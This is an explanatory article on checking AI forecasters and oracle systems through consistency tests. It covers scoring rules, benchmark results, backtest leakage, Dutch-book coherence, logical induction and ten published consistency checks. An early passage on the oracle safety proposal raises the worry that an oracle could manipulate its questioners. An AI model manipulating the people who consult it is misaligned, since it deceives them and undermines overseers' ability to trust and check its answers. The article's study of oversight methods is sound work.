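# Consistency checks for AI forecasting and oracle systems

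## What are AI forecasters and oracle systems, and why are their answers hard to check?

An AI forecaster is an AI system that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. For example, it might give a 35% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. An oracle system is an AI system built to answer questions rather than to act in the world. Oracles are the wider class because they can also answer questions about medicine, mathematics or the flaws in a plan. Answers from both are hard to check because the truth often becomes known too late to help judge them, and sometimes never does. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that don't require knowing the correct answer. One such test is a consistency check, which involves asking the system several logically related questions and examining whether its answers fit together as probability theory requires.

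The oracle began as a safety proposal. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and they worried that a system well beyond it would have great power to direct the future towards goals that might be flawed. An oracle has fewer ways to do that because it only answers questions. Still, their analysis left many problems unsolved. An oracle might manipulate the people who question it, some questions might be unsafe to ask, and its operators would need a way to measure the accuracy of answers they could not have produced themselves.

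AI forecasters are already on sale. Most consist of a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, search tools and helper agents. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system returned 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same direction, and nobody can score them before 2040.

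### Questions, resolutions and scores

A usable forecasting question leaves little room for argument about what happened. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI forecasters, and one question was whether OpenAI would file the first registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Each question comes with background and criteria, fixed in advance, for what counts as a Yes. Metaculus's own bots receive these along with a news summary and the day's date. Their prompt has them write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before giving a percentage.

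Once the deadline passes or the event occurs, somebody applies the criteria and records the outcome as the question's resolution. This resolution can be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point to mistaken and disputed resolutions on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and to an error rate of 1 to 5% where a search system automatically resolved machine-written questions.

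The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. A forecaster that gave 20% on the OpenAI question would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the outcome were Yes and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it were No. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across its questions. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

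The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome because this makes it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its real probability. If the forecaster's real probability is q and it reports p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so reporting any other number raises the expected score, which is worse. With a real probability of 20%, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 0% gives 0.20 and reporting 50% gives 0.25. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes far more heavily.

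Plain accuracy lacks this property. It counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so a forecaster that believes an event is 60% likely gets the same accuracy score if it announces 100%. Paleka and colleagues recommend using accuracy only as a sanity check.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance will happen. Researchers measure this by sorting forecasts into bins by stated probability and counting the Yes outcomes in each. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know little, as Paleka and colleagues show with a papal election. Suppose two forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming Pope. The first gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated, since one out of 100 wins. The second is better informed and gives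 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Its calibration looks worse because one in five of its 10% forecasts came true. But it gets the better (lower) Brier score, roughly 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

The Brier score can mislead when a test mixes common events with rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts the rare events perfectly and answers 50% to the rest averages 0.125. One that has no insight into the rare events but improves its score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1 and comes out ahead. The average therefore barely reflects skill at predicting rare disasters, where foresight might matter most.

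### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusual forecasting skill. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the others from databases of conflicts, share prices and economic statistics. All of them concern events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data, as the research group Epoch AI notes.

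The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round in which the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

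Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores from ForecastBench's index, on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, almost the same as superforecasters at 68.9, but both are far below perfect foresight. Ordinary people score 62.8.

The institute itself acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares today's machines with an old human record on different questions, using a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment strongly criticizes this in *Not So Fast*. It sells the work of human superforecasters and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The market questions raise a second doubt, because entrants receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus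 (2026) calculated that by 11 August 2026 none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of attempts. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. A high score on those questions may therefore depend a good deal on the crowd's judgment, which the system could see in the price.

Metaculus's tournaments avoid both problems, because ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points a question, on a scale where zero means equal performance. In spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935,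 which is no evidence of a difference. This result does not prove that the two groups are equal, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The near parity does not extend to AI forecasters in general, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points.

Experienced forecasters have changed their minds accordingly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judges language models to be close to the best human forecasters, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, which may bias this judgment, but the essay also lists remaining faults, including that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability.

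### Why outcomes alone do not suffice

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask it about the future, wait, and score its answer. The wait can last months or years, and the systems that answered the question about colds in 2026 will be obsolete by the time it resolves. A single outcome is also weak evidence of skill, so separating skill from luck requires a large number of questions. If colds do not halve, for example, a forecast of 7% will score better than one of 20%, even if 20% was the better estimate given what was known in 2026.

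Asking many questions doesn't help either if the answers all depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster would consider what follows from a Republican win and from a Democratic win, and average the two. One that simply assumed a winner would do badly half the time and probably rank first the other half, so when many systems compete, the top one may just have been lucky.

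Some questions never resolve. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the probability of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, the forecast can't be scored, and prediction markets have to refund the bets. Questions about causes are even harder to check. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a bad economy might cause a Democratic victory and then persist, so the two would occur together even if the victory did no harm. No observable event settles whether the victory itself did harm.

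Policymakers most want answers to these questions, but a system that is good at ordinary forecasting may not be good at answering them. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Its researchers are now experimenting with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They can't rerun real events this way, and publishing a forecast about a real event may change the outcome.

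To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers use backtesting. They restrict a system to what was known at some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. But information from after that date leaks into the test by several routes, and Paleka and colleagues give examples of each.

The choice of test questions can give away the answers. Someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster can deduce from a 2025 grading date that the answer is No, because a Yes could not yet have resolved. Dates can also reveal a Yes. Halawi and colleagues built a dataset from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could only have resolved in that window if the war broke out. At least 3.8% of the questions in that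 dataset had resolved early like this. In another dataset, PROPHET, the resolution date gave away the answer to at least 10% of the questions.

Writing new questions from old news reports introduces a different bias, because journalists seldom report that something did not happen. One such dataset asks whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit, a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers reached accuracies above 80% on that dataset's yes-or-no questions by learning shortcuts.

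Search engines can also leak later information into a backtest. Most forecasters search for news, and in a backtest the search must stop at the chosen date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to the years before 2020 and got pages on American politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works, although the date had no such association until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to the time before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. The top result for "jan 6" had the wrong date, so the filter let later information through. The Electoral College article and the Wuhan results suggest a subtler leak, because a present-day search engine ranks old pages using present-day knowledge. A date filter can't prevent this, even if the publication dates are accurate.

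The last route is the model itself, whose training data may extend past its stated cutoff. Developers publish cutoff dates as guidance for users, not as a guarantee. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a good guess, because in October the press was already discussing a possible visit. They advise leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release, which brings back much of the waiting that backtesting was meant to avoid.

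These problems make backtest scores weak evidence for strong claims, even though they don't prove that any particular score is too high. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, therefore does not treat backtests as conclusive proof that a bot has matched superforecasters.

### An error visible before the vote

Suppose a forecaster gives candidate A a 60% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, gives candidate B a 60% chance too. Either number might be reasonable by itself, but only one candidate can win, so their real chances add up to at most 100%. The forecaster's answers add up to 120%, so at least one of them is too high by ten points or more. We can tell this before anyone votes.

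The inconsistency worsens the forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, no matter who wins. If A or B wins, the two 60% forecasts score 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. If a third candidate wins, the total is 0.72. Answering 50% to both questions would have scored 0.50 in every case. Forecasts are coherent when a single probability distribution could produce all of them, and no distribution could produce these two. However, the arithmetic doesn't show which answer is too high, and a forecaster that knew nothing about either candidate could pass the same check by answering 50% to both questions.

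## What makes a set of forecasts coherent?

A trader could make money from the two 60% forecasts for candidates A and B if the forecaster had to trade at its own probabilities. Suppose a share in a candidate pays $1 if that candidate wins and nothing otherwise. The forecaster will then buy or sell either share for 60 cents. The trader sells the forecaster one share in each candidate and collects $1.20. Only one candidate can win, so the trader pays back at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents.

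A Dutch book is a set of bets, made at the forecaster's own prices, on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can make a Dutch book against a set of forecasts exactly when the forecasts are incoherent.

### De Finetti's theorem

Take events E₁ to Eₙ, with a forecast pᵢ for each event Eᵢ. A state is a complete account of which events happen and which don't. Write wᵢ = 1 if Eᵢ happens in a given state and wᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. The trader chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, which is the number of shares to buy, or to sell if the number is negative. Each share costs pᵢ and pays wᵢ, so the trader's profit in that state is

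b₁(w₁ − p₁) + b₂(w₂ − p₂) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ).

The stakes form a Dutch book if this profit is above zero in every possible state. According to de Finetti's theorem, no such stakes exist if and only if some probability distribution over the states fits all the forecasts. A distribution fits if, for each event, the probabilities of the states in which the event happens add up to its forecast pᵢ.

One direction follows from taking averages. If a distribution fits the forecasts, a share in Eᵢ pays pᵢ on average under it, which is its price. Every bet and every combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, so no trader can make money in every state.

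The proof in the other direction is geometric. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, credits it to de Finetti. In the proof, a set of forecasts is a point with one coordinate for each event, and each state is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the state points, with the states' probabilities as weights. For an event and its negation, the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages form the line segment between them. With more events, the averages fill a solid shape with flat faces and no dents.

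Incoherent forecasts lie outside this shape. Let c be the point of the shape nearest to the forecasts p, and let the trader use c − p as the stakes. Because the shape is convex, every state lies at least as far from p as c does, measured along the direction from p to c. The trader's profit in every state is therefore at least the squared distance from p to c. With forecasts of (0.6, 0.6), the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), so the trader sells a tenth of a share in the event and a tenth of a share in its negation. The trader collects 12 cents and pays out 10 cents whether or not the event happens.

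Hájek stresses that the argument for coherence must show both that traders can make Dutch books against incoherent forecasters and that they cannot make them against coherent ones. If coherent forecasters could also be made to lose for certain, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to be coherent.

The theorem also extends to conditional forecasts, through bets that the seller refunds if the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the Democrats win, a 20% chance of a market crash if they win, and a 5% chance that both happen. The last figure should be 10%, half of 20%. A trader buys a share in both happening for 5 cents, sells a conditional share in a crash for 20 cents, and sells a fifth of a share in a Democratic win for 10 cents. If the Democrats lose, the trader refunds the 20 cents and keeps 5. If they win, the two crash bets cancel out whether or not the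 market crashes, and the trader pays 20 cents on the fifth of a share and again keeps 5. Anyone can therefore see before the election that the conditional forecast doesn't fit the other two, even though nobody can score it if the Democrats lose.

### Finding the best Dutch book

Some inconsistencies are worse than others, and the size of the sure profit gives a way to compare them. A trader who doubled every stake would double the profit, so the comparison needs a limit on how much the trader can bet. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, caps the total stake at 1, counting purchases and sales alike, and defines the best Dutch book as the solution to this problem:

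maximise, over all stakes b, the trader's lowest profit in any state, subject to |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The result is the guaranteed profit per unit staked. It can't fall below zero, because the trader can always stake nothing, and it equals zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. The problem can be written as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. One adds a variable t for the guaranteed profit, requires the profit in each state to be at least t, and maximises t. Ordinary software solves such programs quickly if the number of states is manageable.

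For forecasts of 0.6 on an event and 0.6 on its negation, the best stakes are −0.5 and −0.5. The trader sells half a share in each at 0.3 apiece and later pays 0.5 on whichever comes true, making a profit of 0.1 either way.

| Bet | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Half a share sold in the event | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Half a share sold in its negation | +0.3 | −0.2 |
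| Total | +0.1 | +0.1 |

No other stakes guarantee a larger profit. For any b₁ and b₂, the profits in the two states add up to −0.2(b₁ + b₂). The cap limits this sum to at most 0.2, so the lower profit is at most 0.1.

The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. As with the two candidates, at least one forecast has to fall by 0.1 or more, and moving both to 0.5 changes neither by more than 0.1. In general, the largest sure profit per unit staked equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts. Earlier researchers established this rule, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof. Distance here means the largest change to any single forecast, not the straight-line distance, which is about 0.14 for this pair. For forecasts p and q on an event and its negation, the largest sure profit per unit staked is |p + q − 1|/2.

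Andrews proposes starting from a known list of possibilities, such as the combinations of rain and sun in Boston and New York tomorrow, and asking a model for the probabilities of many events made from that list. The logical relations between the events are then known in advance, so the program needs only the model's answers. The arbitrage metric that researchers have used on AI forecasters applies the same principle but measures profit differently.

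### When every small check passes

Suppose three companies might each list on the stock market this year. A forecaster gives each company a 50% chance of listing and gives zero chance to any two both listing. The forecasts about any two companies are consistent, because they fit a case where exactly one of the two lists and each is equally likely to be the one. But the forecasts about all three are inconsistent, because if no two companies can both list, their chances can't add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 150%.

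To exploit this, a trader sells a share in each company's listing for 50 cents. For each pair of companies, the trader also buys a share that pays $1 if both list, at a price of zero. The sales bring in $1.50. If one company lists, the trader pays $1. If two list, the trader pays $2 and gets $1 back from the pair share. If all three list, the trader pays $3 and gets $3 back. The trader therefore makes at least 50 cents on a total stake of six shares, or about 0.083 per unit. The linear program for any two of the companies would show a profit of zero.

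In a medical example from *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019), a doctor believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and studies show that each gene is present in 60% of patients. The hypothesis implies that every patient has at least one of any two of the genes, which is compatible with the figures for those two. But the three figures together refute the hypothesis, because they add up to 180%, and they would add up to at least 200% if every patient had two or more of the genes.

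In the 19th century, the English logician George Boole raised the general problem of which numerical constraints follow from the logical relations between events. He called these constraints "conditions of possible experience". *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (Abramsky, 2020) describes a simple family of them. If at most K of a list of statements can be true together, their probabilities can add up to at most K. The three companies give six statements: one for each company, that it lists, and one for each pair, that they do not both list. At most four of these can be true together, but the forecasts for them add up to 4.5, and the excess of 0.5 is the trader's 50 cents.

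### Why full coherence is hard to verify

The linear program can check all the forecasts at once, but this is practical only for a few questions because the program needs a constraint for each possible combination of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in up to 1,024 ways, and thirty events in more than a billion.

Some methods avoid listing every state, but none is known to be fast in all cases. The problem is NP-complete, and Finger explains why. If every forecast is 100%, the forecasts are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together. Checking that is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known fast general method. Checking coherence is at least as hard, because it includes satisfiability as a special case.

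A coherent set of forecasts always has a short proof of its coherence. If any probability distribution fits k forecasts, so does one that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 states. Anyone given that distribution can quickly check that it fits. It is harder to find such a distribution or to show that none exists.

As Abramsky recounts, the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky showed that checking coherence remains NP-complete even when the only forecasts are for single events and for pairs of events happening together, as with the three companies.

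In practice, researchers check small groups of questions. A set of 100 questions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which a computer can check easily. Dragonevskiy orders these checks by how many forecasts the trader may combine in one book. The trader's best profit never falls as that number grows, and it reaches its true value when the trader may use every forecast. A forecaster that passes every check on groups of up to three may therefore still be inconsistent across larger groups.

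### Coherence for a limited reasoner

Full coherence is hard for a forecaster to achieve, as well as for a computer to check. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Arithmetic settles the claim, so a coherent forecaster must give it a probability of 100% if it is true and zero if it is false. A reasonable person who hasn't done the calculation would say 10%, since there are ten possible digits, but a trader who has done it could take money from that person without risk. De Finetti's standard therefore requires logical omniscience, or knowing every consequence of what one knows.

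Garrabrant and colleagues replaced that standard with a weaker one that a computer program can meet. They imagine a forecaster that publishes a price every day for each statement in a mathematical language, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders see the day's prices and buy or sell. A trader exploits the forecaster if its possible wealth grows without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. Its possible wealth is what its holdings could be worth under any assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what the process has proved so far.

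A forecaster is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient, roughly, if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some power of n. This excludes traders that win only by doing enormous calculations the forecaster couldn't have done. The bound on losses excludes traders that double their bet after every loss and come out ahead only because they can risk any amount.

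The main result is that logical inductors exist, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for one. Several good properties follow from the single rule about traders. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same team, sketches why each price eventually settles down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, which the rule forbids. The prices also become coherent in the limit, for reasons much like those behind de Finetti's theorem.

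Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee on its own. Suppose a program will print a single number. A forecaster could give 100% both to the claim that it will print 0 and to the claim that it will print 1 until the program finished, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. With a logical inductor, if claims like these keep arriving and an efficient method can recognise that they exclude each other, the prices must come to reflect this before the answers are known, or a trader would profit from the pattern. Similarly, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7 when it has no efficient way to calculate such digits.

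These guarantees concern the long run, with no useful bound on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical, and no one has shown that a language model meets the criterion. But logical induction gives partial coherence a sensible meaning, because it measures a forecaster by the inconsistencies that a reasoner with limited time could find.

### Does a sure loss show irrationality?

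De Finetti's theorem is uncontroversial as mathematics. Philosophers have long used it to argue for the bolder claim that anyone with incoherent degrees of belief is irrational, and this inference has drawn many objections.

The simplest objection to the Dutch book argument is that people can refuse to bet, and most will never meet a trader who wants to exploit them. Hájek compares the mere possibility of a sure loss to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which faces only those who go there but is hardly a reason to stay away. Another objection is that an incoherent person can also make a sure gain, if the trader takes the wrong side of each bet. Hájek calls this a Czech book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he answers this objection by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then also make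 sure gains when somebody offers them better prices than their own, but only incoherent people can be made to take sure losses.

Other objections are to the link between beliefs and prices. In an example Hájek borrows, you may think it unlikely that you would ever know the CIA was spying on you, given that it was. But a bet that you would know, refunded if there is no spying, is excellent because you would learn of the spying when the bet was settled. The price you would pay for the bet is therefore far above your conditional probability.

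Another problem is that most Dutch books rely on the assumption that anyone who would accept each bet separately must accept them all together. The encyclopedia describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might happily make either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to make both, since losing both would leave him without the fare.

Even a guaranteed loss might not show that the beliefs themselves are at fault. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortured everyone who violated the probability axioms. Obeying the axioms would then be prudent, but the torture would not be evidence that incoherent beliefs were mistaken. A later M-Phi post, *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), also rejects the inference that beliefs are irrational because they lead to bad results.

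Defenders reply that a Dutch book matters because it illustrates an inconsistency that is already there, not because of the money lost. This reading goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. If A and B can't both happen, a share in each together pay exactly what a share in "A or B" pays, so someone who prices the pair differently from the single share has put two values on the same thing. This is persuasive for the 60% forecasts, but it doesn't cover every case. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and is less than certain of it. That person is incoherent without having put two values on the same thing. The reply also assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of the bets' separate values, which the man at the bus stop would dispute.

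Christensen tried to take preferences out of the argument. He considered an agent that cares only about money and values every dollar equally. He argued that if this agent's beliefs make each of several bets look fair, but the bets together must lose money, then the beliefs are defective, both in this agent and in anyone else who holds them. The encyclopedia's objection is that the loss comes from the beliefs together with the agent's preferences, so it doesn't show that the beliefs alone are defective.

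Tests of AI forecasters can avoid most of this dispute. They need only the mathematical fact that no probability distribution fits the forecasts, so at least one forecast must differ from the right probability, whatever that is. The trader's profit measures the size of the error. The bus fare doesn't matter either, because Brier scores add up across questions. The objection about unknown logical truths still applies. Missing a relation that takes a long proof to discover is more excusable than giving 60% to both an event and its negation, so a fair test should use relations that are plain from the wording.

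### Coherent forecasts can be wrong

Forecasts for an event and its negation are coherent if they add up to 100%, so 1% and 99% are as coherent as 99% and 1%. If events have no logical connection, any probabilities for them are coherent under de Finetti's theorem. A forecaster asked about 100 such events could pick the probabilities at random. Certainty about a false story can also be coherent, since a distribution may put all its probability on one state.

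Once a set of answers passes the linear program, no further test of the same answers can find a violation of probability theory. But as Andrews points out, the distribution behind them could be arbitrary, and a model can be coherent and badly calibrated. Correcting incoherent forecasts improves their total Brier score, as a later section explains, but the corrected forecasts may still be poor.

Dragonevskiy saw this happen when training a small language model to give probabilities that a trader could not profit from. The model stayed accurate in some runs, but in others its answers became coherent but useless. It either gave every probability as 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. The consistency measures improved in those runs, and the failure showed up only on questions with known answers, where two of the four trained models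 no longer did better than chance at simple chains of inference.

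## How is a consistency check built and scored?

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the general form of a consistency check as a relation between questions, such as one being the negation of the other, paired with a rule that their true answers must obey. A person can confirm how the questions are related without knowing any of the answers. Fluri and colleagues compare the method to software testing, which can find bugs but can't show that none remain.

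### Chess, bail and sports records

Fluri and colleagues began with chess because computers play it far better than people do. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates each position between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, and no human can say whether a rating of 0.3 is correct. But anyone who knows the rules can see that turning the board around shouldn't change the rating if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Making the only legal move shouldn't change it either. Leela's ratings agreed closely for most of these pairs of positions, but turning or mirroring the board could change a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%.

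In their legal test, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant each one bail. They then asked again with the records altered, for instance by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Hardly anyone would defend that pattern, even though lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail.

The forecasting tests of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 used four checks. The first asked for the probabilities of an event and its negation, and the second asked about the same event in several wordings. The third asked for predictions of quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The fourth asked for the probabilities of two events and of each event given the other. These four probabilities must satisfy Bayes' rule, under which P(A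 given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A).

Fluri and colleagues gave each check its own score between 0 and 1 and counted anything above 0.2 as a strong violation. For an event and its negation, the score was how far the sum of the two forecasts was from 1. For Bayes' rule, it was the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation. For the sports records, it depended on how well the order of the forecasts matched the order of the years.

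A score of 0.2 means something different for each check. For an event and its negation, it means the two probabilities add up to 20 percentage points more or less than 100%. For Bayes' rule, it means a gap of only four points, because the score is the square root of the gap. The score for sports records ignores the size of the error, so a forecast that the record will worsen by a hundredth of a second counts as much as one that it will worsen by a full second. It therefore makes little sense to average these scores or use them to decide which check a model does worst on.

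The negation score also fails to distinguish forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation from forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums miss 1 by 0.1. In the second pair, the forecast for the event implies an 11% chance that it won't happen, while the forecast for the negation puts that chance at 1%, so an insurer would charge eleven times as much if it relied on the first forecast instead of the second.

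In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues dealt with both faults. They derived every check's score from the same quantity, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They also raised the number of checks to ten and automated question writing.

### The ten checks

In the table, P, Q and R are events, F(P) is the forecast for P, and "P or Q" includes the case where both happen.

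| Check | Questions | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not P | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P; Q, which means the same as P | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | P; Q, which follows from P | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| AndOr | P; Q; P and Q; P or Q | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q) |
| And | P; Q; P and Q | F(P and Q) is no lower than 0 or F(P) + F(Q) − 1, and no higher than F(P) or F(Q) |
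| Or | P; Q; P or Q | F(P or Q) is no lower than F(P) or F(Q), and no higher than 1 or F(P) + F(Q) |
| But | P; Q but not P; P or Q | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Cond | P; Q given P; P and Q | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| CondCond | P; Q given P; R given P and Q; all three | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(all three) |
| ExpEvidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

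Some checks are stricter than others. With forecasts of 0.7 for P and 0.6 for Q, the And check accepts any forecast between 0.3 and 0.6 for both happening, and the Or check accepts any forecast from 0.7 to 1 for at least one happening. A forecaster who answers 0.3 for both and 0.7 for at least one would pass these two checks but fail AndOr, which requires those answers to have the same sum as the forecasts for P and Q. The answers add up to 1, while the forecasts for P and Q add up to 1.3.

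The Cond check applies the definition of conditional probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 0.4 chance of winning an election (P) and a 0.5 chance of raising a certain tax if it wins (Q given P). To be consistent, the forecaster must give a 0.2 chance to the party winning and raising the tax. Out of 100 possible futures, the party wins in 40 and raises the tax in half of those. CondCond adds a third event. If the forecaster also gives the tax a 0.25 chance of surviving in court once the party has won and raised it, the chance of all three events must be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.05.

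ExpEvidence checks a forecast by splitting it into cases. Suppose the forecaster gives a party a 0.4 chance of winning an election, and gives a recession a 0.5 chance if the party wins and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. The overall forecast for a recession must then be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.32. Any other number would mean that the forecaster's estimate depends on whether the question is split by election outcome.

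The conditional checks also catch some uninformative forecasters. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, as Paleka and colleagues point out. It also passes Consequence, And, Or and AndOr. However, it fails Cond, because the check requires an answer of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 where the forecaster gives 0.5. It fails CondCond and But for similar reasons.

Paleka and colleagues suggest extending the list of checks by asking a forecaster which of two events is more likely and comparing the answer with the probability it gives each event. They left out a check for how a forecaster updates on evidence because the conditional checks already cover the probabilities involved.

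### From a base question to a tuple

Building a check starts with base questions, which Paleka and colleagues got from three sources. They collected more than 500 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets and kept the 242 that passed a quality check. They used language models to write others from news articles, and had GPT-4o invent more about events up to 2028 from topic labels such as "Brazil" and "NBA". Every question has a title, a body with the resolution criteria, and a resolution date.

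News reports are biased towards things that happened. To offset this, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o make new versions of the questions drawn from articles by replacing one or two details. It turned a question about whether India would report a successful winter crop of wheat and rapeseed into one about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane and another about Turkey's wheat and hazelnuts. A model with web access then looked up the outcomes. The researchers needed these only to compare consistency with accuracy, because the consistency score doesn't use outcomes.

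GPT-4o next turns the base questions into question tuples, the small sets of related questions on which the checks run. Negation needs only one base question, but a check such as And combines two. Most combinations would produce questions nobody would ask, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. A forecaster's answers to such questions might reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones.

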